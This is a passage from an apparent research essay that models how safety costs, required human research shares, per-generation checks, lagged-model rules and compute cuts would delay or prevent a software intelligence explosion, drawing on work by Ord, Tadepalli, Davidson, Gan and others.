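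Cotton-Barratt gives two main reasons for the later fall. First, by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the general theory of supervising and aligning smarter ones. Second, there should be ways to build a mind that is designed to think safely and so needs little oversight, even if the first safe systems need a lot. He says he is not very confident in this picture.

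The expected fall in the required tax is the less secure half of the argument. Will Aldred, commenting on Cotton-Barratt's essay, gave only a 30 or 40% chance that superintelligence would by default be competent at philosophy, even if it were trying to do what its developers wanted. He pointed out that the leading models of 2024 improved much more in subjects with clear right answers than in other subjects. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety work needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but cannot be tested yet. He expects developers to be able to train this skill on problems whose answers they know. If they can't, the required tax might stay high or keep rising.

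A tax with a finite peak cannot prevent an explosion, but it can cause a long delay. Suppose that, in the case with r = 1.2, safety work imposes a 1,000% tax on research productivity between the tenth and fifteenth doublings and nothing at other times. Those five doublings then take 24 months instead of 2.2, so the singularity moves from month 15 to month 37. Cotton-Barratt's curve averages over all spending so far, so while the curve is climbing, safety takes a larger share of current effort than the curve shows. A vertical jump in the curve would mean halting capabilities research until safety spending caught up.

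Another argument is that the tax might never get very high. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe AI agents only for the tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which it estimates are under 1% of the total. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much as usual, the total cost rises by only 9%. If half of all tasks needed these agents, the total cost would be five and a half times as large, so the tax stays low only if greater capability does not make many more tasks dangerous.

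How much safety work a developer should do also depends on when the work is most useful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers during an 18-month takeoff. Danger rises with capability, but in his baseline case the best plan devotes a lot of computing power to safety early and then lets that amount fall relative to what customers get, because early knowledge reduces the risk at every later stage. Gan contrasts this with growth models by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a richer society moves more of its resources into safety because extra consumption matters less to it. His result depends on the assumptions that lost customer services count equally at every date, that the danger ends with the takeoff, and that safety learning depends on the share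 of computing power rather than the amount.

Safety work does not have to slow AI research in Gan's model. If the laboratory takes the chips for it from customers, who get 45% of them at the start, capabilities research keeps its share and every milestone arrives on time. Even if safety work needed steeply rising amounts of computing, it would not affect the feedback loop until the laboratory had no more customer computing to divert.

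### Keeping people in some research tasks

A developer or a government could instead require that people do part of the research. A data centre can run more copies of an AI but can't copy human researchers, so the human part of the work grows slowly while the rest speeds up. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily extra work on some research tasks makes up for too little on others.

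At σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas), extra work on automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of work on human tasks, though at a worsening rate. If people keep a share h of the tasks, research effort is proportional to (C × A)^(1−h). Each doubling of AI workers then multiplies effort by 2^(1−h) instead of 2, so the return to research falls from r to r(1−h). The arithmetic is the same as for a rising cost. At r = 1.2, keeping people in 10% of tasks lowers the return to 1.08, which still allows an explosion. To prevent one, people must keep at least a sixth of the tasks.

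The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones presented a broader version of this result for a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. With Cobb-Douglas production, output can become infinite in finite time if machines take over enough tasks, even if they never take over all of them. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out an error in one step of the published proof and supplied a correct proof of the same result.

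If σ is below 1, research tasks are complements and the total is limited by the scarce ones, which Aghion and colleagues describe as "what is essential but hard to improve". They find that growth then does not explode unless machines can do every task. They give the example of computers, which became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016 without any acceleration in economic growth.

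Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, works out the exact limit for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. With a permanent human share h and a fixed research staff, research effort can never exceed

h^(−1/(1−σ)) × the effort of the same staff with no AI

The formula multiplies two gains. People who used to cover every task can focus on a fraction h of them, so each of those tasks gets 1/h times as much human work. Unlimited AI work on the other tasks also makes up for part of the shortage of human work, which gives a second factor of h^(−σ/(1−σ)). At h = 10% and σ = 0.61, the first factor is 10 and the second is about 37, so the limit is about 370 times the all-human level. With the same h and σ = 0, AI work can't make up for any of the shortage, so the limit is 10 times that level.

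| Permanent human share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 59 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

In the right-hand column, where substitution is fairly easy, the cap can be so high that AI would reach other limits first. Published models of AI-driven growth usually use a σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Tadepalli uses 0.61 and considers a range from 0 to 0.83. These numbers are based mostly on how whole economies substitute machines for workers, so they are weak evidence about research tasks inside an AI company.

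Once effort is close to the cap, adding AI workers hardly helps, and progress slows as it does in a field with a fixed staff, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If σ is below 1, any permanent human share of tasks, even one in a thousand, ends the explosion, whereas at σ = 1 a small share only weakens it. Whether σ is below 1 or equal to 1 therefore matters more than the exact size of the share.

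### How much progress comes before the cap

Tadepalli's formula for research effort also describes the approach to the cap over time. Suppose the chips and human staff are fixed, AI researchers initially do as much work as the humans, and λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.6. The first doubling takes one month in every case.

| Who does the research | Cap on effort (all-human level = 1) | First ten doublings (months) | Twenty doublings (months) |
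|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do every task | None | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| People keep 10% of tasks, σ = 0.61 | 370 | 7.4 | 53 |
| People keep 10% of tasks, σ = 0 | 10 | 26 | 800 |

With σ = 0.61, the human share delays the first thousandfold improvement by less than six weeks. Progress keeps accelerating until software is about 130 times as efficient as at the start, and its growth rate drops below the starting value only after about a 2,400-fold improvement. The next ten doublings take almost four years instead of under a month. If σ were 0, the cap would limit progress almost at once, and a millionfold improvement would take 67 years.

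A permanent human share therefore slows progress mainly once it is already fast. If most of the danger comes after the first thousandfold improvement (about ten doublings), the rule adds years when they are useful. If AI becomes dangerous before then, the rule adds too little time to help unless σ is low.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in February 2026. It gives another sense of how far AI could go without an explosion. In the model, tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and the fraction f of tasks that AI can do approaches 100% without reaching it. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as much human work as it did originally, or 100 times as much at 99% automation.

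The model rules out a software explosion by design. Even at the most favourable parameter values in its ranges, the human share shrinks too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research. With a fixed number of chips, software efficiency would keep accelerating only if automation contributed an exponent above 0.3, and the model's ranges allow at most about 0.23. Still, if chips and staff grow as METR expects, AI efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035 in most simulations, and research output by a factor of 300 to 3,000.

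The human share in METR's model shrinks whenever AI learns a new task, unlike a share fixed by law. The human share would also shrink under a rule that people must keep doing the tasks AI "cannot yet do reliably".

### Redefining or evading the human share

The obvious objection to a permanent human share is that it would not last, because developers would have strong reasons to reclassify tasks, automate everything except a human signature, or reorganise research so that the protected tasks mattered less. Chan and colleagues name hard-to-automate tasks as a possible natural bottleneck in an intelligence explosion. A rule would create such a bottleneck deliberately, against the interests of the developers it slows down.

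Tadepalli's model shows how fast the human share would have to erode for the explosion to survive. In the model, a software intelligence explosion requires two conditions, and a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on the other:

- AI must become efficient enough, fast enough, for its growing workforce to outrun the rising difficulty of research. If efficiency grows in step with A, this is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
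- The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. If the share falls as A^(−μ), then μ must be above (1−σ)/r.

If the efficiency condition fails, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI workforce across more work, while people become the bottleneck if the automation condition fails. Tadepalli's calibration suggests that the efficiency condition is currently harder to meet, so he proposes limiting efficiency gains as the more direct way to prevent an explosion. A strict human share targets the automation condition by setting μ to zero.

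At r = 1.2 and σ = 0.61, an explosion can continue only if the human share of tasks shrinks by at least about 20% with every doubling of software efficiency. A rule that initially reserved 10% of tasks for humans would have to erode to about 0.1% over twenty doublings. If σ were 0, the share would have to fall by 44% with each doubling. A rule that erodes more slowly than the required rate still ends the explosion eventually.

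In an explosion, software doubles at shorter and shorter intervals, so the human share would have to shrink faster and faster in calendar time. If companies and regulators instead relax the rule at a steady pace, cutting the human share by 20% a year, there is no singularity. Aghion and colleagues show that a fixed number of researchers then concentrates on a steadily shrinking set of tasks, so effective research effort grows only exponentially. At r = 1.2 and σ = 0.61, software would settle into doubling about once a year, a quarter of the current pace that Davidson and Houlden assume.

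The objection therefore works only if the erosion keeps pace with AI progress. That might happen if AI systems drafted the task definitions, or if the rule let developers drop a task as soon as AI passed some test on it. A rule that named specific tasks and required a slow public process to change them would be much harder to erode that quickly.

A developer could also keep the human-only tasks but make the people doing them more productive, for example with AI tools that summarise results for a human reviewer. Tadepalli's model holds each person's output on these tasks fixed. If tools doubled that output, the cap would double, and the explosion would continue for about one more doubling of effort. To remove the cap, the tools would have to improve almost as fast as the AI. At r = 1.2, each person's output would have to rise by at least 78% every time software efficiency doubled. At that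 rate the reviewer would soon be approving work without examining it.

How much human work slows research depends on how the developer organises that work. Burtsev notes that a research system can pass on most of its gains with many people taking part, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently. A heavily automated system can lose most of its gains if its results fail evaluation. The number of people involved would therefore be a poor measure of whether a rule was slowing the loop.

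The kind of work that people keep also matters. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that finding new architectures and theoretical insights is a serial process, so adding more AI agents does not speed it up. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could still do a year of this work in a few days. If people had to do it instead, neither more copies of the AI nor faster AI thinking would speed it up. Developers could easily design around a rule that reserved routine paperwork for people. In the model, a task that they can replace with other work has a high σ and therefore a high cap or none at all.

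Enforcing any such rule would require a list of research tasks and a way to measure who does them. Tadepalli points out that no comprehensive list exists. Anthropic has sorted its model development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is, but it has published only the overall shares. Without the full list, an outside inspector could not tell whether a company had kept people in 10% of its research or had redrawn the categories to reach 10%.

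## What happens when every new generation of AI has to wait for a check?

A waiting rule would be easier to enforce than a required human share of research, because an inspector mostly has to compare dates. Suppose a developer must test each new generation of AI for half a month before using it for research. The total wait would then depend on the number of generations. When r is above 1, the standard model fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, which would be impossible if each doubling required even a minute of waiting.

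### Progress in rounds

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord models research feedback as a series of rounds, each of which takes time. He compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps in AI research can be much longer. A new kind of chipmaking machine can take decades to design and a better training method can take months, though an AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model, in seconds.

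Let A_n be the level of software after n rounds of the loop, and let f(A_n) be the gain from the next round:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Each round has its own generation time, T_n, so n rounds take

t_n = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n

Ord's theorem is that software reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, however many rounds there are. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time.
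- A_n eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

The proof starts with the case where the generation times have no finite total. Only finitely many rounds can then happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so software is still finite on that date. If A_n never passes some finite level, software stays at or below that level even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times do have a finite total and A_n has no upper bound, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date and carry software past every level.

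Large gains per round cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. A million rounds would take only about 14 times as long as the first one, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies software by an enormous factor. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first, the total time is finite, at about 100 times the first round. A singularity then follows even if the gains shrink with every round, provided they still add up without limit.

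A minimum wait for each generation rules out a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time. If every round takes at least half a month, at most 24 rounds fit into a year, and 24 finite gains add up to a finite total. A minimum of one second also rules it out, because the number of rounds in a year is still finite.

### Fast growth without a singularity

Suppose each round adds the square of the current level, so f(A) = A². Starting from 1, software goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At half a month per round, this three-millionfold improvement takes two and a half months. In the last round software doubles nearly eleven times, about once every 1.4 days, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero in later rounds.

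In the standard model, doubling times that shrink by a constant factor lead to a singularity, but not when each round takes a fixed time. Ord therefore says that developers should measure generation time. In his example, software grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Software would never become infinite if this pattern continued, even though it looks like the start of a singularity.

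A few rounds of data cannot settle the question, because the theorem depends on every later round too. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

He considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also continue. If each round multiplies software by a constant factor, growth speeds up while the rounds get shorter, then settles into a fast exponential once they reach their minimum length.

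With a half-month check in every round, no round could take less than half a month. If each round doubled software efficiency, growth could approach but not exceed 24 doublings a year, or about 17-millionfold. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency currently doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold gain. Holding progress to that pace would require a three-month wait per doubling.

### A worked example

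Suppose the first generation takes six months, the next takes three, the one after that 1.5, and so on. These times add up to 12 months, so there is a singularity after a year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar pattern in 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of their own chips, and each doubling halves the time to the next. The table shows how long the first generations take under three different safety costs.

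| Rounds completed | No safety cost (months) | Single half-month delay | Constant 10% loss of research speed | Half-month check in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 22.0 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 62.0 |

The single delay moves the singularity to 12.5 months, and the constant cost moves it to 13.3 months. With a check in every round there is no singularity, because each further round adds at least half a month.

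The check amounts to a proportional cost that rises as the cycles shorten. If a round needs T months of research and c months of checking, the check takes up c/(T+c) of the cycle. For a half-month check, that is 8% when the research takes six months, 25% when it takes a month and a half, and 68% when it takes a week. By the tenth round, the research takes under nine hours and the check takes up 98% of the cycle.

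A safety cost that rises towards 100% may still rise too slowly to prevent an explosion, but the share of each cycle taken by a fixed check always rises fast enough. Once research takes much less time than the check, halving the research time also roughly halves the share of the cycle left for research. These two effects cancel out, so each cycle still takes about as long as the check.

If every doubling of software efficiency counts as a generation, the same half-month check adds ten months over twenty doublings, whatever the value of r. At r = 0.8, the doublings take 42 months without checks, so the checks lengthen that time by about a quarter, roughly as much as a permanent 20% cut in research productivity. At r = 1.6, the doublings take only 5.2 months without checks, so the checks nearly triple that time and cause almost eight times as much delay as the 20% cut.

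These figures depend on what counts as a generation. A developer that packed four doublings into each new model would face five checks instead of twenty, and lose two and a half months instead of ten. The rule would therefore encourage bigger jumps between checks. Ord lists larger jumps per release among the dangers of AI-driven research because they leave society fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. Requiring a check after every fixed increase in measured capability would remove this incentive, but regulators would need a measure that companies could not easily game.

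### Doing research with older models

A developer could continue its research with older AI systems while it waits, and a government could limit it to those systems. The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training some minimum number of months earlier, perhaps nine.

If D is the required age, the research workforce at date t depends on software as it was at t − D. The difficulty of finding the next idea still depends on software as it is now. Jones's law becomes

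dA/dt = δ × (C × A(t−D))^λ × A(t)^(1−β)

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, proved that this equation has no singularity for any r, as long as D is above zero. Their proof uses the quantity B = A^β, which grows according to

dB/dt = K × B(t−D)^r

where K = β × δ × C^λ is a constant. The current level of software has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the speed of B depends only on the past.

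We can divide the future into windows of length D. During the first window, models from before the start do all the research, and their levels are known and finite. B therefore rises at a finite speed for a finite time, so it is finite at the end of the window. During the second window, models from the first do the research, and their levels are also finite, so the same reasoning applies. Every date lies in a window that comes after finitely many others, so the software level is finite on every date.

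Li and colleagues also proved the result for a version in which discoveries arrive at random times, so it does not depend on progress being smooth.

Growth can still be faster than exponential when r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r every D months. With r = 1.386 and D = 3 months, that logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Burtsev found a matching limit in his own delayed model, where extra research capacity can speed up the amplification of a small gain only until its rate reaches the logarithm of his reproduction number, divided by the delay. Going faster would require a shorter delay or a higher reproduction number.

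In the earlier case with r = 1.6, software without the rule improves a millionfold in 5.2 months and reaches the singularity at 5.3. If the nine-month rule applies and, to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that software had not improved in the nine months before the start, it is about 15 times as efficient after nine months, 250 times after 18, 11,000 times after 27 and two million times after three years. The first millionfold improvement then takes 35 months, nearly seven times as long as without the rule. At r = 0.8, the same improvement takes about 76 months with the rule instead of 42, less than twice as long.

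### Why the rule bites harder in fast takeoffs

The faster software improves, the more the rule reduces the work that AI can do. If software efficiency has doubled once in the past nine months, the permitted models do half as much work on the same chips as the newest ones could. After three doublings they do an eighth as much, and after nine doublings about 0.2%.

The rule also slows progress less than it otherwise would, because slower progress leaves the permitted models less out of date. The table includes this effect under the assumptions of steady exponential growth (r = 1) and λ = 0.5.

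| Software doubling time without the rule | Doubling time with a nine-month rule | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 39 months | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 15 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 5.4 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 2.9 months | 2.9 times |
| 1 week | 7 weeks | 7 times |

These figures also assume that AI does all the research. If people still do most of it, relying on old models slows the developer only a little, however fast progress is. The AI Futures Project points out that sceptics of rapid self-improvement may therefore be willing to accept the rule, since they expect it to change little. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff would expect the rule to have a large effect at the stage when it matters most.

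### Ways around the wait

Developers could automate the checks. If AI systems write, run and interpret the tests, better AI shortens the check as well as the research. Developers could also run tests in parallel, which would reduce the wait to the length of the longest test. If the half-month check in the worked example also halves with every round, the checks add up to one month and the singularity comes at 13 months. If each check takes 90% as long as the one before, they add up to five months and the singularity comes at 17 months.

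A check that shortens more slowly can rule out a singularity without causing much delay. If the nth check takes half a month divided by n, the total time spent on checks grows without limit, but the first twenty add only 1.8 months. The Zeno condition concerns infinitely many rounds, so in practice it is more useful to know how long the checks take over the rounds that matter. Only a part of the check that AI cannot speed up, such as a fixed period of human review, sets a lasting minimum on its length.

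Generations can also overlap. A company that takes six months to build each model might release one every month by having six in progress at once. A discovery made with January's model still reaches the research workforce in July, so Ord's theorem applies to the six-month generation time, not the one-month interval between releases. Overlap does help the developer, because research continues during every check. The resulting lag slows progress less than a halt would, but it still rules out a singularity.

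Another objection is that AI development already has a similar wait. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimated that training a leading model takes about three months. Better algorithms can shorten this time, but only if the developer uses some of the gain to train an equally capable model faster instead of a more capable one in the same time.

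Under the note's median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because one more doubling is used to halve the training time. Progress still accelerates, but a little less quickly. Retraining slows the most extreme takeoffs most, because where one doubling would otherwise be enough, it requires two.

The delay is larger if AI research becomes fully automated before developers have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, the singularity comes after about 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it comes after about 16 months if the first training run takes 100 days, and 10 months if it takes 30 days. Training never reaches a minimum time in any of these cases. In a simpler example from Eth and Davidson, the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long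 as the one before, so all the runs together take 20 months. If each later run takes 75% as long, the total is eight months.

If training time reaches a minimum, that minimum alone rules out a singularity, and a check can only add to the delay. If training always takes three months, a half-month check lengthens each cycle by at most a sixth, which is a modest, constant slowdown. It might add no delay if evaluators can test unfinished versions of the model during training. If training takes only a day, the same check would take up 94% of the cycle. A short check is therefore mainly a safeguard for the case where training becomes very fast.

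However, AI can keep improving without a new model. Developers can write better prompts, give an existing model better tools, make it run more efficiently or adjust it with a short round of extra training. A check that applies only to newly trained models would miss these gains, and so would a rule that lets old models run on new, more efficient software. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a second channel through which improvements reach researchers immediately.

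Suppose the lagged equation is extended so that a fraction q of every gain, measured in doublings, speeds up the permitted models immediately, while the rest arrives after the delay. Research effort is then C × A(t)^q × A(t−D)^(1−q). Within any window, the delayed part stays finite and above zero, so it affects the speed of progress but not whether a singularity occurs. That depends on the immediate part, and software has a singularity only if q × r is above 1.

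At r = 1.2, more than 83% of each gain would have to bypass the delay. At r = 1.6 the threshold is about 63%, and at r = 3 it is a third. A waiting rule can therefore tolerate some leakage, but less as the feedback gets stronger. To keep leakage low, regulators would have to cover the software that runs the older models as well as the models themselves.

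## Does it matter whether the cost falls on computing power, and whether computing power keeps growing?

AI research needs both AI workers and chips to train and test new models. A rule that confines the research to older models weakens the AI workforce, but the developer can still run as many experiments as its chips allow. The calculations so far treat research as AI work on a fixed stock of chips, so they leave out this distinction and the additional chips that developers keep buying.

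Both affect how much a safety measure delays AI progress. Cutting the scarcer research input slows research much more than making the same cut to the plentiful one. If the stock of chips keeps growing, a permanent cut in research computing power delays any given level of AI by at most the time it takes for chip growth to make up for the cut.

### AI workers and experiments

Suppose that research effort R depends on two inputs, the work L done by AI researchers and the experiments E that they run:

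R = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI work and experiments. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of E × L. The equal weights are only for simplicity.

Suppose AI work has grown a thousandfold since L and E were equal, while the number of experiments has stayed the same. The table shows how much research effort falls if a safety measure removes 20% of one input.

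| σ | Loss from 20% less AI work | Loss from 20% fewer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20% |
| 0.83 | 4.5% | 16% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.6% |

When σ is below 1, AI work and experiments are complements. At σ = 0.5, a developer could assign a fifth of its AI researchers to monitoring and lose almost no research, because they were mostly waiting for results. A rule that cancelled a fifth of the experiments would cut research by a fifth. When σ is above 1, extra AI work can replace missing experiments, and diverting AI researchers to monitoring slows research more than cancelling experiments does.

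The table applies only to costs that a developer cannot shift from one input to the other, such as slow approval of an AI researcher's actions or a limit on the number of experiments. A loss of chips can be shifted, because the chips that run AI researchers could run experiments instead. If monitoring takes 20% of all research chips, the developer can spread the loss over both inputs, and research effort falls by 20% at any σ.

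Whether a software intelligence explosion can happen with a fixed supply of chips also depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, r above 1 is enough. If σ equals 1, the need for experiments weakens the feedback in the same way as a permanent human share of tasks. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Under that condition, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

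### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI developers: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A developer that wants the most research for its money will respond by using more computing power per researcher, and σ measures the size of the response. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and the developer responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2.

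This method gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 observations, one for each company and year. If this estimate is right, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes.

Researchers may have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which have grown enormously. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu replaced research computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research computing power divided by the computing power used for training. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

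Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that the technology news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. When they calculated the price of chips differently, the first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line at 1. The data also end in 2024, so they measure how human researchers, rather than AI researchers, combine with chips.

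Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers also need chips to run AI researchers and to train the final model, and that a shortage of chips for either use could become the limit.

### How tight is the bottleneck?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the compute bottleneck will probably not matter until late in an explosion. He starts from the sceptics' best calculation, which holds the number of chips fixed and gives chips and AI work equal weight. Unlimited AI work can then speed up software progress by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily AI work can substitute for chips. The limit is 2 at σ = 0.5 and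 32 at σ = 0.83. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for US manufacturing, which implies a limit of about 6.

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. A limit of 6 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only sixfold, and he finds any limit below 10 implausible.

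Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If they halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with such models. A sceptic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that only near-frontier experiments count and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments those chips could run therefore fell sharply, without an obvious slowdown in software progress. This is good evidence against σ near zero, though it doesn't show whether σ is 0.8 or 1.

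His preferred range for σ is 0.83 to 1, and the exact value within it makes little difference until AI work has grown by about five orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of a very large software explosion, in which software alone raises effective training computing by five orders of magnitude in under a year, at 10 to 40%. For safety costs, his range implies that losing AI work slows progress about as much as losing experiments early in a takeoff. By the time AI work has grown a thousandfold, losing experiments slows progress almost four times as much if σ is 0.83.

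### When the stock of chips grows

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff in which computing power keeps growing. The speed of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is capability, on a scale from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. K is the developer's computing power, which grows at a rate G, and x is the share used for capabilities research. The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly progress responds to research computing power. In Gan's scenario it is 0.5, so quadrupling research computing power doubles the speed of progress. The function φ(F) (phi) represents the feedback from capability to research speed, since a more capable AI does research faster. Jones's law with AI researchers fits this form, with A in place of F and ε equal to λ.

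Dividing both sides by φ(F) and adding up over time gives

∫ dF/φ(F) = (x × K₀)^ε × (e^(εGt) − 1)/(εG)

where K₀ is the computing power at the start. The left side depends only on the level of capability, so each level requires a fixed amount of accumulated research. Suppose that a safety cost now reduces the research share x to a fraction s of its former size. (Earlier, s was the fraction of research speed that remained.) A level that would have arrived at time t arrives at a later time t′, and the two sides balance when

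e^(εGt′) − 1 = s^(−ε) × (e^(εGt) − 1)

Because s^(−ε) is at least 1, e^(εGt′) cannot exceed s^(−ε) × e^(εGt). Taking logarithms and dividing by εG gives a limit on the delay:

t′ − t ≤ ln(1/s)/G

Neither φ nor ε appears in the limit, so it holds however strong the feedback is. This is because, after ln(1/s)/G months, the stock of chips has grown by a factor of 1/s, so the smaller research share provides as much computing power as the full share did at the start. From then on, the developer could follow the original path with a delay of ln(1/s)/G months, even if it had made no progress before then.

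In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so cutting research computing by 10% delays any milestone by less than a month, and halving it causes a delay of at most six months. The table compares these limits with the delay at the end of a takeoff that would otherwise take 18 months.

| Cut in research computing | Delay with chips fixed (months) | Delay with chips doubling every six months | Limit for any milestone |
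|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 85% (from a 50% share to 7.7%) | 27.9 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

The last row shows a case Gan simulated, in which the takeoff ends at month 30 instead of month 18. The delay is always shorter than both the limit and the stretch that applies when the stock of chips is fixed. The stretch is the better estimate of the delay in a takeoff of a few weeks, because the stock of chips hardly changes in that time, while the limit is the better estimate in a long takeoff.

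Growing computing power makes the biggest difference when feedback is weak. With fixed chips and r = 0.8, a 20% cut in productivity added 11 years to the 53 doublings at the far end of Davidson and Houlden's range. If chips doubled every six months, it would add less than five months. (For a cut in research productivity instead of research computing, the limit is 1/ε times as long.)

Also, when chips are multiplying, an even larger share of the time a constant cut adds comes early. In Gan's scenario, about 11 of the 12 months in the table's last row fall in the lower half of the capability range. This strengthens the AI Futures Project's complaint that constant cuts mostly add time with weaker AI.

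Gan calls a six-month doubling time a fast case, and notes that Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about that often between mid-2025 and mid-2026. With a one-year doubling time, all the limits would be twice as long. The limits also depend on later chips being as useful for research as earlier ones. If useful experiments had to grow in size along with the largest training runs, more chips would not mean more experiments. A safety cost that took a fifth of the experiments but did not affect training would then slow research permanently.

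### Cutting the level or the growth rate

Cutting the share of chips used for research lowers the amount of research computing but not its growth rate. Slowing chip purchases lowers the growth rate, so the loss keeps growing. Gan's equation gives the delay from each measure under his parameters.

| Milestone arrives without any cut | Delay from halving research computing (months) | Delay from halving its growth rate (months) |
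|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| After 18 months | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| After 36 months | 5.4 | 16 |
| After 72 months | 5.9 | 49 |

The two have about the same effect over 18 months, but over six years the slower growth has eight times the effect. A safety cost that takes a growing share of chips can act like slower growth. If the stock of chips doubled every six months and the share left for research halved in the same time, research computing would not grow.

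In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR measures this length by how long the task takes a person. They assumed that algorithms improve only through computing power spent on experiments, and not through adding researchers, human or AI. Task length and computing power had both grown exponentially at steady rates since 2019, so under this assumption the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of computing power.

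In OpenAI's own spending projections, growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive four years later than the earlier trend implies, and with 80% reliability seven years later. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

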